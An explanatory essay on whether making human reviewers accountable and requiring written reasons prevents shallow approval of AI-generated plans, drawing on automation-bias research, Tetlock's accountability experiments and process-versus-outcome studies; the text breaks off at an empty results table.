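# Accountability and written reasons as safeguards against shallow approval of AI plans

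## What shallow approval is and what a duty to justify is meant to change

Many organisations that use AI systems have a person approve or reject the system's plan before staff or software carry it out. The plan might be a course of treatment, a ruling on an application or a set of changes to a computer program. This review only protects anyone if the reviewer would notice a bad plan. Shallow approval means approving a plan or recommendation without examining it well enough to notice a serious flaw. One proposed safeguard is to make reviewers answerable for their decisions and have them write down their reasons. The idea is much older than AI. Courts, hospitals and immigration offices have all used versions of it, and psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1980s.

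Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They also warn of an "illusion of human control", which arises when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly counts oversight as effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

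### Open agency, and why it needs good approval

Some proposals for safe AI rely heavily on approval. Eric Drexler, a researcher long associated with Oxford, argues for "open agencies", which he contrasts with a single opaque agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. In an open agency, generative models produce several competing plans on request, separate critics help compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with limited budgets while monitors report back. Large human projects already run this way. People can read the plans because they are written out for others to act on, and Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* has humans choose among plans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.

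Separating planning from selection means that nobody has to trust the planner completely, since people can reject a bad plan at the selection stage. But if those people approve whatever they receive, the planner is in effect making the decisions, and the separation is mostly nominal. Drexler's design has other defences (independent critics, small steps, monitoring), so one careless approver won't necessarily make it fail. Still, the more an organisation relies on human selection to catch bad plans, the more protection it loses when selection becomes a formality.

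*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every small action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to how risky and how reversible the action is. Each approval then covers more actions, including details the reviewer never saw. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a wrong value that the agent later passes to a tool. Missing that error isn't shallow approval, because even the most careful review of the plan would not have revealed it. And if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, the person is only being notified.

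### Shallow approval and automation bias

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect users to keep approving plans "they have not meaningfully reviewed" unless developers and employers change how oversight works. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop attending to what they are approving. They also cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

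The extreme case of shallow approval is the rubber stamp, which Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, defines as approval that would have been given regardless of content. Shallow approval also includes that of a reviewer who reads the summary and would have objected to something outrageous, but misses the serious flaw on the second page. It is hard to spot from outside because, as Lumbroso notes, a reviewer can deliberate carefully and give a one-word approval, or write a long justification without deliberating at all. A shallow approval can also be correct. If 95 plans in 100 are sound, a reviewer who approves them all without reading will be right 95 times and have little occasion to discover the problem.

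Automation bias is one cause of shallow approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. Someone reviewing an AI plan can overlook a danger because the system raised no warning, or approve a step that the case file contradicts.

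The effect can be large even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience clearly reduced the effect without removing it. The researchers had invented the suggestions and chosen the error rate, so these figures don't carry over directly to any real product.

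Shallow approval can have causes other than automation bias. A reviewer may be tired, have forty seconds per case, or not know the subject. Having to give reasons might make a capable but inattentive reviewer look harder. It seems unlikely to make up for a lack of knowledge or time, and writing the reasons takes time itself.

### What a justification requirement has to settle

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to others, with consequences. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) breaks it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. A justification requirement is a narrower rule that a decision is not complete until the decider has recorded reasons for it. The two often occur together, but each can exist with little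 or none of the other. If nobody ever reads the reasons entered in a text box, the requirement to enter them creates hardly any accountability. A supervisor who might telephone to ask why someone approved a particular plan creates accountability without any form.

Anyone who designs such a requirement has five choices to make, whether or not they notice making them.

Accountability for an approval could fall on the individual who clicked approve, a team, or a manager further up. If several people sign, each may assume that another did the checking. Mitchell and colleagues would also not give the overseer's role to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

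How well a duty to justify works depends heavily on whether the decider knows what the audience, the person or body who may demand an explanation, wants to hear. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The form that helped in his research made people expect, before they had committed themselves, to answer to an audience they respected but whose views they did not know. When people know the audience's views, as when a manager obviously wants the queue cleared by Friday, they have the easier option of agreeing with them.

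Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision, whatever its result, while under outcome accountability they answer only for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) sets out the standard complaint against each. Outcome accountability punishes bad luck, and process accountability can become a ritual in which people follow the accepted steps and then use them to excuse poor results. An approved plan produces a result that somebody can inspect, but a rejected plan usually doesn't, because nobody carries it out. A reviewer who answers only for visible outcomes will therefore hear about the flawed plans they approved and seldom about the sound ones they blocked, which gives them a reason to reject more plans, whether sound or flawed.

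The effect of a duty to justify depends on whether reviewers learn of it before or after they decide. If they know beforehand, they can look for objections a critic might raise before settling on a view, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. If they find out after committing themselves, they tend to put most of their effort into bolstering, that is, gathering arguments for the position they have already taken. A screen that shows a box for reasons only after the reviewer has pressed "approve" gives notice too late, at least the first time; a reviewer who has seen the screen before knows to expect the box.

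A rule can require reasons for approval, for rejection, or for both. Lumbroso discusses an example from felony sentencing in Virginia, where a ticked box, based on a risk score, recommended some nonviolent offenders for an alternative to prison. Judges had to write reasons only when they departed from the official sentencing range, and the state had widened that range to include the recommended alternative, so they could follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why. Stevenson and Doleac, the economists whose study Lumbroso draws on, found that judges gave Black defendants terms 12–24% longer than they gave White defendants with the same risk score. Because no rule required reasons for those choices, the disparity was visible only in aggregate statistics. Lumbroso notes that the study doesn't show whether compulsory reasons would have narrowed the gap.

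### Three ways a requirement could work

Most such rules are meant to make reviewers think more carefully. The reviewer expects to explain the decision, imagines the explanation failing, and goes back to check the weak point. Mitchell and colleagues list techniques for encouraging this directly. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the system's recommendation, or answer a short prompt at a high-stakes moment, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" If a requirement works this way, reviewers should catch flaws they would otherwise miss.

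A requirement to give written reasons can also change decisions because writing takes effort. When rejecting a plan takes a paragraph and approving it takes a click, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the plan. Requiring the paragraph for approval instead gives the reviewer a similar reason to reject. If reviewers currently approve too many dangerous plans, the extra effort may prevent harm even if nobody thinks any harder, but it will also hold up plans that deserved to pass, because it applies to sound and flawed plans alike.

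Written reasons may also be useful later, as a record that someone else can check, even if writing them didn't change the decision. Lumbroso proposes that each important decision state the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form a third party can test. An auditor can check "Approved because the old version still calls a service that we have shut down", since that claim could be false, but has nothing to check in "Approved, looks fine". Lumbroso gives an example from a software project he maintains, where a written recommendation to switch off a default setting rested on a premise about the code. A collaborator checked the code and found that the setting had been off since 2022, and the project withdrew the recommendation. Lumbroso doesn't claim that the error was caught because of the written record. Some courts enforce a comparable duty. In New Jersey, judges who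 decide civil cases without a jury must state their findings and legal conclusions, and the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment in which the judge had not explained how he arrived at the sum he awarded.

A record only works in this way if somebody reads it. Otherwise reviewers can satisfy the rule with stock wording that doesn't refer to the particular case. Lumbroso calls the result "a stamp with more boxes". Reading the records also affects how people review, because reviewers have an audience only while they believe that an auditor samples their reasons.

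### Discernment

A drop in approvals looks like vigilance, so it is easy to misjudge whether a duty to justify has improved review. Discernment is the ability to tell sound plans from flawed ones, as distinct from approving more or fewer plans overall. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, draw the same distinction using signal detection theory, a standard framework for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. They separate sensitivity, how well a person detects errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence.

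Suppose a reviewer receives 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a serious flaw. Before a rule requires written reasons, the reviewer rejects 8 of the sound plans and 2 of the flawed ones. The table compares two possible outcomes after the rule takes effect.

| | Sound plans rejected (of 80) | Flawed plans rejected (of 20) | Flawed plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 8 | 2 | 18 of 90 (20%) |
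| After: stricter, no more discerning | 24 | 6 | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| After: more discerning | 16 | 14 | 6 of 70 (9%) |

In the middle row, the reviewer catches three times as many flawed plans but also blocks three times as many sound ones, so an approved plan is exactly as likely to be flawed as it was before. Rejecting plans at random would have had the same effect. The bottom row has the same number of approvals as the middle row, so anyone who watched only the approval rate could not tell the two apart.

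Real reviewers usually start with some discernment, which makes the comparison harder. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of flawed plans rejected, *F* is the share of sound plans rejected, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose a reviewer rejects 40% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, so that *d′* is about 1.03. If they merely become more suspicious, and start rejecting 30% of sound plans, the usual version of the model predicts that they will reject about 69% of flawed ones with *d′* unchanged. Rejections of flawed plans have risen by 29 percentage points and rejections of sound plans by only 20, yet the reviewer is no better at telling them apart. (The approved plans do contain a smaller share of flawed ones, so the stricter policy may be worth having if flaws are very costly. It's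 just a different achievement.)

A justification requirement may help reviewers tell sound plans from flawed ones, change how often they approve plans, or only add text. Counting approvals or completed forms is not enough to determine which. Evaluators also need to know which plans were flawed, including among those the reviewers rejected. One way to find out is to plant known errors among the plans and see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues include this check among their proposals, though few organisations that demand written reasons are likely to have tried it.

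## Experiments on who the audience is: Tetlock's studies of accountability

In the early 1980s, most laboratory research on judgment looked at people who answered alone and anonymously. Philip Tetlock, then a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this research overlooked the fact that people at work have to explain nearly every decision to somebody. In a 1985 essay that Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises, he proposed thinking of decision-makers as politicians who want to keep the approval of the people they answer to. Politicians find it easiest to agree with voters when they know what voters want, but they need to prepare for objections from several directions when they don't, and they have to defend their votes once they have cast them.

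Tetlock calls agreeing with the audience the acceptability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which the decider picks an answer the audience will like and skips weighing alternatives. The politician's other two responses are pre-emptive self-criticism and bolstering. A rule that makes reviewers justify their approvals could produce any of the three, but only pre-emptive self-criticism is likely to turn up a flaw in the plan.

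### The studies from 1983 to 1987

In one of two relevant experiments that Tetlock published in 1983, participants expected to justify their political opinions to somebody. Those who knew that this person was liberal or conservative shifted their stated opinions in that direction, and their thinking was no more complex than usual. Those who knew nothing about the person's views didn't shift their opinions but thought in more complex ways, apparently trying to anticipate a critic's objections.

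The other experiment was about first impressions. Participants considered the evidence in a murder trial. In this kind of task, people tend to show a primacy effect, giving early evidence more weight than equally strong later evidence. Participants who expected to justify their judgment showed no primacy effect and also remembered more of the evidence. But as Psych Safety notes, the benefit appeared only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment. Their better memory suggests that accountability changed how they read the evidence, which an instruction given afterward could not do.

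Neither experiment shows that accountable people were right more often, because political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong and removing an order effect doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) used a task with right answers. Participants saw how real people had responded to 16 items from a personality questionnaire, then predicted those people's other responses. Accountability made the predictions more accurate and brought participants' confidence closer to their accuracy, but again only when they were told about it before they saw the evidence. Of Tetlock's early experiments, this comes closest to showing a gain in discernment.

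### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, studied all three responses in one experiment. They randomly assigned 325 participants to eight groups and asked everyone about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Two of the groups learned that everything they wrote was confidential and untraceable. The others also learned that they would later have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some knew nothing about this partner, while others expected a consistent liberal or a consistent conservative.

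The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Four groups had five minutes to list their thoughts about each issue and then marked their positions on rating scales, which the accountable participants knew their partner would see. The other four groups marked their positions first and listed their thoughts afterwards. In both orders, the accountable participants knew about the discussion before they took a position.

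Two trained scorers rated the participants' written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many distinct sides of an issue a person recognises and how well the person connects them. One participant, who wrote that capital punishment is barbaric and that no crime could justify it, scored 1. Another, who was torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person, scored 3. A participant scored 5 for explaining why victims and criminals see the matter differently, then supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. The score doesn't depend on which side a person takes, so supporters and opponents of a policy can score equally high or low.

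The table gives the average results. Higher attitude scores, also on a scale from 1 to 7, are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

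The evidence for pre-emptive self-criticism comes from the only one of the six accountable groups with clearly higher complexity. Its members did not know their partner's views and wrote their thoughts before taking a position. Among people who took a position first, accountability lowered complexity whoever the audience was. The two unaccountable groups scored about the same, so taking a position in private had no such effect. Bolstering therefore seems to require both a commitment and someone to defend it to.

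The participants who showed bolstering knew before they chose that they would have to justify the choice, yet their written thoughts were simpler than those of people who answered to nobody. Telling reviewers that they will have to give reasons may therefore not be enough, and an approval form may need to have them write those reasons before choosing. However, the scorers could only rate what people wrote down. Participants might have weighed both sides before marking the scale and then recorded only the side they chose. If so, their thinking was better than the table suggests, but an auditor who later read their reasons would find none of their doubts.

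The attitude scores show people moving towards an audience whose views they knew. Participants who listed their thoughts first and expected a liberal partner gave answers about 0.7 points more liberal than the unaccountable group did, and those who expected a conservative moved about 0.4 points the other way. Tetlock and colleagues had thought of this as a nearly automatic reflex, so they expected it in both orders. It disappeared among people who had to take a position straight away. They concluded that participants had used the thinking time to imagine how their partner saw the issue and had partly come round to that view. (Only partly: when they adjusted for the thoughts people had listed, the shift shrank but did not vanish, which leaves room for some plain flattery.)

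If that reading is right, "heuristic" is a slightly misleading word for what happened. The finding would also be more worrying, because a reviewer who knows what the manager wants may put in real effort and still reach the manager's answer, and may sincerely believe it.

Knowing the audience's views did not always make people one-sided, though. The researchers also measured what share of each person's thoughts fell on the side that person favoured most. Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a conservative partner were as two-sided as those who knew nothing about their partner. Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones overall, so most of them disagreed with a conservative partner. You may still consider objections to your own view a little when you know your audience disagrees with you, but you won't when a manager wants you to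 approve something you were already inclined to approve.

These effects are modest. The group with the most complex thinking averaged 2.05 on a seven-point scale, where a score of 2 means that a person hinted at another side to the question, for instance by adding a qualification. The accountability was also mild, consisting of one taped conversation with a fellow participant and no consequences afterwards. Stronger accountability might have larger effects, but it might also frighten people into bolstering. In a study by Fox and Staw that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers were most likely to commit more resources to a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

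### When thinking harder makes the answer worse

More complex thinking helps if the person's mistake was to ignore relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, studied what happens when much of the available information is useless. They had 160 students predict the college grades of a student called Robert. Some participants learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that he called himself cheerful, or that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of the students in a preliminary test had judged each of these extra facts worthless for predicting grades. The researchers told participants to predict 3.0, roughly the Berkeley average, if they felt they had no useful information.

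When given only the study hours, accountable and unaccountable participants made similar predictions, which differed from 3.0 by an average of 0.62 and 0.58 grade points respectively. Adding the irrelevant facts reduced the average difference to 0.32 for unaccountable participants and 0.11 for accountable ones. This is the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information. It was stronger among the accountable participants, whose predictions barely reflected the study hours, the only relevant fact they had.

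Their written thoughts show how they did it. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third inferred from his occasional sport that he had plenty of energy and would do well. The same thing happened when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Irrelevant facts about the patient cut the average distance from the midpoint of an 11-point scale from 2.35 to 1.45 among unaccountable participants, and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones.

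Accountable participants used all the information they were given, but accountability did not make them, in Tetlock and Boettger's words, "more discriminating judges of the usefulness of that information". When they had only the useful fact, their predictions were no more cautious than those of unaccountable participants. When they also had further relevant facts pointing the same way, their predictions were more extreme, which suggests they were not simply playing safe by staying near the middle.

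They also raise a good objection to their own interpretation. In ordinary conversation people don't mention things that have no bearing on the subject, so participants could reasonably have assumed that the researchers included the tennis for a reason. The dilution effect might then be a sensible response to an odd situation, and any mistake lay in trusting whoever chose the facts. The effect would still be a problem when reviewing AI plans. A reviewer is likely to assume that everything in a plan is relevant, and a long plan may contain a lot of harmless background around one alarming step. A conscientious reviewer who tries to weigh every paragraph could end up less alarmed than someone who read only that step.

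### The conditions for accountability to help

By the end of the 1990s there were enough results, pointing in enough directions, for a large review. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when accountability weakens a bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes the bias worse. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later boiled Tetlock's conditions for even-handed thinking down to these:

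- People learn that they will be accountable before they form any opinion.
- They do not know the audience's views.
- They believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

Lerner and Tetlock also want an audience that has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about how people reached a judgment than what they concluded, which makes this a form of process accountability.

The first two conditions rule out bolstering and simple agreement, and an audience that knows the subject is hard to bluff. If any one of these conditions is missing, people have an easier way to get through the conversation than thinking hard.

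Even when all these conditions hold, accountability reduces only some kinds of bias. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, which reviews the earlier findings before testing several remedies, reports that accountability helps only when people make mistakes because they neglect relevant cues or pay too little attention to how they are deciding. That description fits the primacy effect and the reviewer who approves without reading, but not ignorance or the dilution effect, in which people already use too many cues.

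Outside these conditions, accountability has a poor record. Tetlock and Mellers list studies in which it made people keep putting money into failing investments or accept plausible but wrong reasoning. Hall (2015) adds increased age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations to the list. Later work is mixed. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* calls accountability a promising remedy and cites experiments in which students who expected to justify their decisions showed less favouritism towards their own group. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither process nor outcome accountability reduced people's tendency to judge moral character by their own interests. This research therefore can't support or refute a proposal as vague as "make reviewers accountable".

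### Advertising staff and their departments

Almost all of these participants were students answering to a stranger. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) tested accountability on account, research and creative staff at several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting to evaluate advertisements, each participant privately judged 12 ads, received research data about them, and then predicted in numbers how much consumers would like each one. Only some participants expected to answer for their predictions, and some of the research was much less informative than the rest. A statistical model estimated how heavily each person had relied on the research and on their own earlier judgment.

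Accountability made the departments differ more in how much they relied on the research. Account and research staff, whose supervisors favour numbers and analysis, relied on it more when they were accountable. Creative staff, whose department values empathy and personal judgment, relied on it less. Both groups faced the same demand, with the same ads and the same kind of data, but each moved towards the style of reasoning that its own department respected. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", because people were defending a way of deciding rather than a particular answer, and warns that it may make agreement harder in a mixed group.

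Accountable participants who received uninformative research relied more on their own judgment, which suggests that they had noticed how weak the data were. They did better than the students who were told about Robert's tennis, perhaps because the staff knew their subject. But accountability also raised participants' confidence whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas in Tetlock and Kim's experiment it had made confidence more realistic. A reviewer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate makes the approval process worse, because anyone reading the reasons will tend to treat the confidence as information.

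All the participants had recorded a private judgment before they saw the research, so some of the creative staff may have been protecting their earlier opinion as well as pleasing their department. But the account and research staff had also recorded judgments beforehand, and they moved the other way, so earlier commitment can't be the whole explanation.

Brown's result also shows how hard it is to create an unknown audience inside an organisation, because the staff came to the experiment with years of experience of what their supervisors count as a good reason. Patil and colleagues make a related criticism of the laboratory research as a whole. Experimenters were usually deliberately vague about what would count as a good way of deciding, whereas organisations tend to have well-known norms about this, which employees can satisfy without thinking very hard. Small changes in wording may also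 matter. "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" and "justify your views" are both requests for reasons, but they give people quite different impressions of who is asking and why.

### Two reviewers of the same plan

Suppose an AI system draws up a plan to move a company's customer records to a new database. A step on the second page deletes the backups before anyone has tested the new database. The company requires written reasons for approval.

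One reviewer sends her reasons to a manager who is known to want the move finished this week, so she knows before she starts reading that approval will need no defence. If she behaves like the participants in 1989, she will spend her time thinking about the manager's side of the matter, which is that the old system keeps failing and customers are complaining. Both are real considerations, and she can write them down honestly. The task gives her no reason to look for problems on page two, and if she does notice the deletion step, she can easily add that the team has handled such moves before.

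Another reviewer sends his reasons to an auditor whose views he doesn't know. The auditor might object to recklessness or to pointless delay, so the reviewer's best preparation is to find the worst thing in the plan and decide whether it is bad enough to hold up the work. That makes him more likely to reach the deletion step and ask about it. This assumes that he writes his reasons before he presses "approve" and expects the auditor to understand databases.

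I expect the reviewer who answers to the auditor to do better, but three things could spoil the arrangement. First, reviewers may work out the auditor's views. If auditors complain only about accidents, reviewers will soon learn that auditors like caution and reject more plans to please them. The company could counter this by having auditors examine rejections as well.

The reviewer also still has a manager, who sits in the same room, whereas the auditor may write only twice a year. Brown's advertising staff were still influenced by their departments during an experiment. One remedy is for the manager to withhold their opinion until the review is over. In a 1985 essay, Tetlock suggested studying a similar arrangement, the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation argue for competing options without knowing the top leadership's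 views.

None of these experiments involved approving an AI system's output. Linda Skitka, one of Tetlock's co-authors in 1989, later tested accountability on people using automated aids in a flight simulator, but work on written reasons and modern AI is only beginning. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), which concerns AI suggestions in academic writing, describes the evidence for required justification as limited. It discusses an earlier study in which students logged which AI suggestions they accepted and why, and reported that their critical thinking had improved. But the students had also been trained to work with AI, and the researchers relied on broad learning outcomes and the students' own impressions, so the study doesn't show whether writing the reasons led them to reject any bad suggestions.

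## Process versus outcome: forecasting and judgment experiments

Once an organisation has decided whom a reviewer answers to, it still has to choose between process and outcome accountability. Most psychologists who compared the two in the 1990s favoured process accountability. Outcome accountability has done better in some later work, most notably in a ten-month experiment, and there is also reason to think the early experiments made process accountability look better than it is.

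### The early case for process accountability

Simonson and Staw published one of the first comparisons of process and outcome accountability in 1992. Participants decided how much more to put into a failing course of action, and those who expected to justify how they had decided committed less than those who expected to answer for the results. Simonson and Staw suggested that organisations could use process accountability to get out of bad investments.

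Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) reported two experiments in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*. Participants estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. In the first experiment, process accountability improved their calibration. (A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they say 70%.) In the second, it improved discrimination, meaning that the probabilities participants gave better separated things that turned out true from things that turned out false. Plan reviewers need a similar ability. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that overall accuracy did not improve, and that process-accountable participants also used irrelevant information more often.

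Outcome accountability mostly made the judgments noisier, meaning that people's probabilities went up and down for reasons unrelated to what they were predicting. The loss of accuracy is easiest to see with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. For a question with two possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared gaps between each answer's probability and the truth (1 for the answer that turned out right, 0 for the other). A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

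Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A forecaster who always says 70% will have an average score of 0.42. Another says 50% half the time and 90% the other half, depending on irrelevant details. Her average score is worse, at 0.50, but her forecasts also average 70%, so anyone who checked only for bias would see nothing wrong.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability gives people a reason to be right without telling them how. They also suspected that stress was involved, since people can't fully control results, but the evidence for this is thin. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, found only one study that had measured stress, and levels in that study were about the same under process and outcome accountability.

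The early comparisons may also have been unfair. Patil and colleagues noticed that participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that somebody is interested in it. Many participants under outcome accountability met nobody and received a bonus if their answers were close enough to the right ones. If people work better when they feel respected, the interview may explain some of the advantage of process accountability. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also failed to replicate Simonson and Staw's result in two studies published in 2020.

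### Clues that add up and clues that interact

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which participants learned to predict a number from several clues. Process accountability consistently led to better predictions than outcome accountability when the effects of the clues added up, but this advantage disappeared when the effect of one clue depended on another.

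Reviewing a plan can involve either kind of judgment. Suppose running a data transfer during office hours causes two hours of disruption and using a slow network link causes three. A plan that does both causes five. A reviewer can weight each feature separately and add up the weights.

Now suppose the plan may delete the old records, and the backup may be broken. Either problem alone does no damage, because one copy of the records survives. If both occur, the company loses the records for good, say 10 points of damage. If all four combinations are equally common, the best rule that just adds points for each problem predicts 7.5 points of damage when both are present and 2.5 when only one is. Even a reviewer who applies this rule carefully will therefore overestimate the risk of harmless plans and underestimate the disaster.

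De Langhe and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two ways of judging. In cue abstraction, a person works out how much each clue matters and combines the weights. In exemplar memory, the person compares the new case with similar cases they remember. Having to justify the process improves cue abstraction but not exemplar memory, and only exemplar memory copes well when clues interact. The benefit also depended on how people scored on a scale of rational thinking. Low scorers applied cue abstraction more consistently when they had to justify their process.

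(Patil and colleagues cite this work as showing that outcome accountability improved performance when the clues interacted. De Langhe and colleagues themselves claim only that process accountability lost its advantage.)

The result suggests only that expecting to explain yourself won't help you find an interaction you don't already know about. Written reasons may still help with known interactions. Participants had to discover the pattern from examples, whereas a database engineer already knows that deletion and a broken backup are a bad combination and can easily say so.

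Sluga repeated the version in which the clues add up, using the original instructions. Participants played a marketing manager who predicts the popularity of phones designed for elderly people, which differed in colour, size, shape and keyboard. After each prediction, they saw the phone's actual popularity. Some participants knew they would later see one of the phones again and have to justify how they could determine its popularity, and that only the quality of their argument would count. The rest knew only their accuracy would count.

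Process-accountable participants again did better on average, but the difference was about half as large as in the original study, and the data were also compatible with no difference. They knew somewhat better what made a phone popular but, contrary to what Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found, were no better at judging when their own predictions were right. In a second version of the task, two of the four features had no bearing on popularity. Sluga saw no sign that process accountability did worse here, as the dilution effect found by Tetlock and Boettger might have led one to expect.

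### Justifying the process compared with not justifying it

Most of these studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so a difference between the two could mean that one helps or that the other hurts. Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their process with people who didn't. Participants estimated how toxic imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The effects of these features were multiplied in the first experiment (144 participants) and added in the second (110 participants).

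Training consisted of 250 estimates, each followed by the right answer. After 20 of these estimates, chosen at random, participants in the justification group had to explain in writing how they had reached their figure, clearly enough for someone else to reach the same one. The closer the other person came to that figure, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. Because participants didn't know in advance which estimates they would have to explain, they had a reason to think about all of them. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback.

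Justifying their estimates made no noticeable difference to people's accuracy in either experiment. In the first, the results were about 5.5 times as probable if justification had no effect as if it had one. In the second, where earlier research gave the most reason to expect a benefit, the results were about 11 times as probable if justification brought no improvement as if it brought some. Justification also didn't change which strategy people used. It slightly lowered their confidence, but only in the estimates they had just explained.

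The quality of people's written explanations was also almost unrelated to how accurate their judgments were. People mostly mentioned superficial features of the bugs. This weakens the case for identifying careless reviewers by reading their reasons. It may be less of a problem in plan review, where a reader can check the claims in a justification against the plan.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that outcome accountability may have harmed judgment in the earlier studies, and that process accountability may have looked good mainly because it avoided that harm. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their design. Twenty explanations in 250 trials may be too few to change anyone's habits. Participants also earned money for accuracy on every trial, whether or not they had to explain themselves, so even the comparison group had something like outcome accountability. The experiments are therefore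 best seen as a test of whether written reasons help people who already get quick feedback and have a stake in being right, and here the reasons made no difference.

### The ten-month forecasting tournament

All the experiments described so far took place in the laboratory, where the experimenters knew the right answers. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) examines accountability over a longer period, when nobody knows the answers in advance. The experiment ran between August 2014 and June 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities, could write justifications, and could change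 their forecasts until a question closed.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the others in teams. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting, which covered such things as checking how often similar events had happened before and updating forecasts as news came in. The groups differed in what their scores depended on:

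- Outcome-accountable forecasters received Brier scores as questions closed, about three times a month. They could use the course or ignore it.
- Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it reflected behaviour that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and including links in justifications. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the justifications for usefulness and good use of the course.
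- Hybrid forecasters received both kinds of score, with equal weight.

Process-accountable forecasters also learned how the questions turned out, but they didn't get their detailed accuracy scores until the season was over.

Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging the forecasts within each and scoring the averages. They also measured how persuasive the justifications were by recording how often a rater changed their own forecast after reading one.

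| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Readings that led the rater to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
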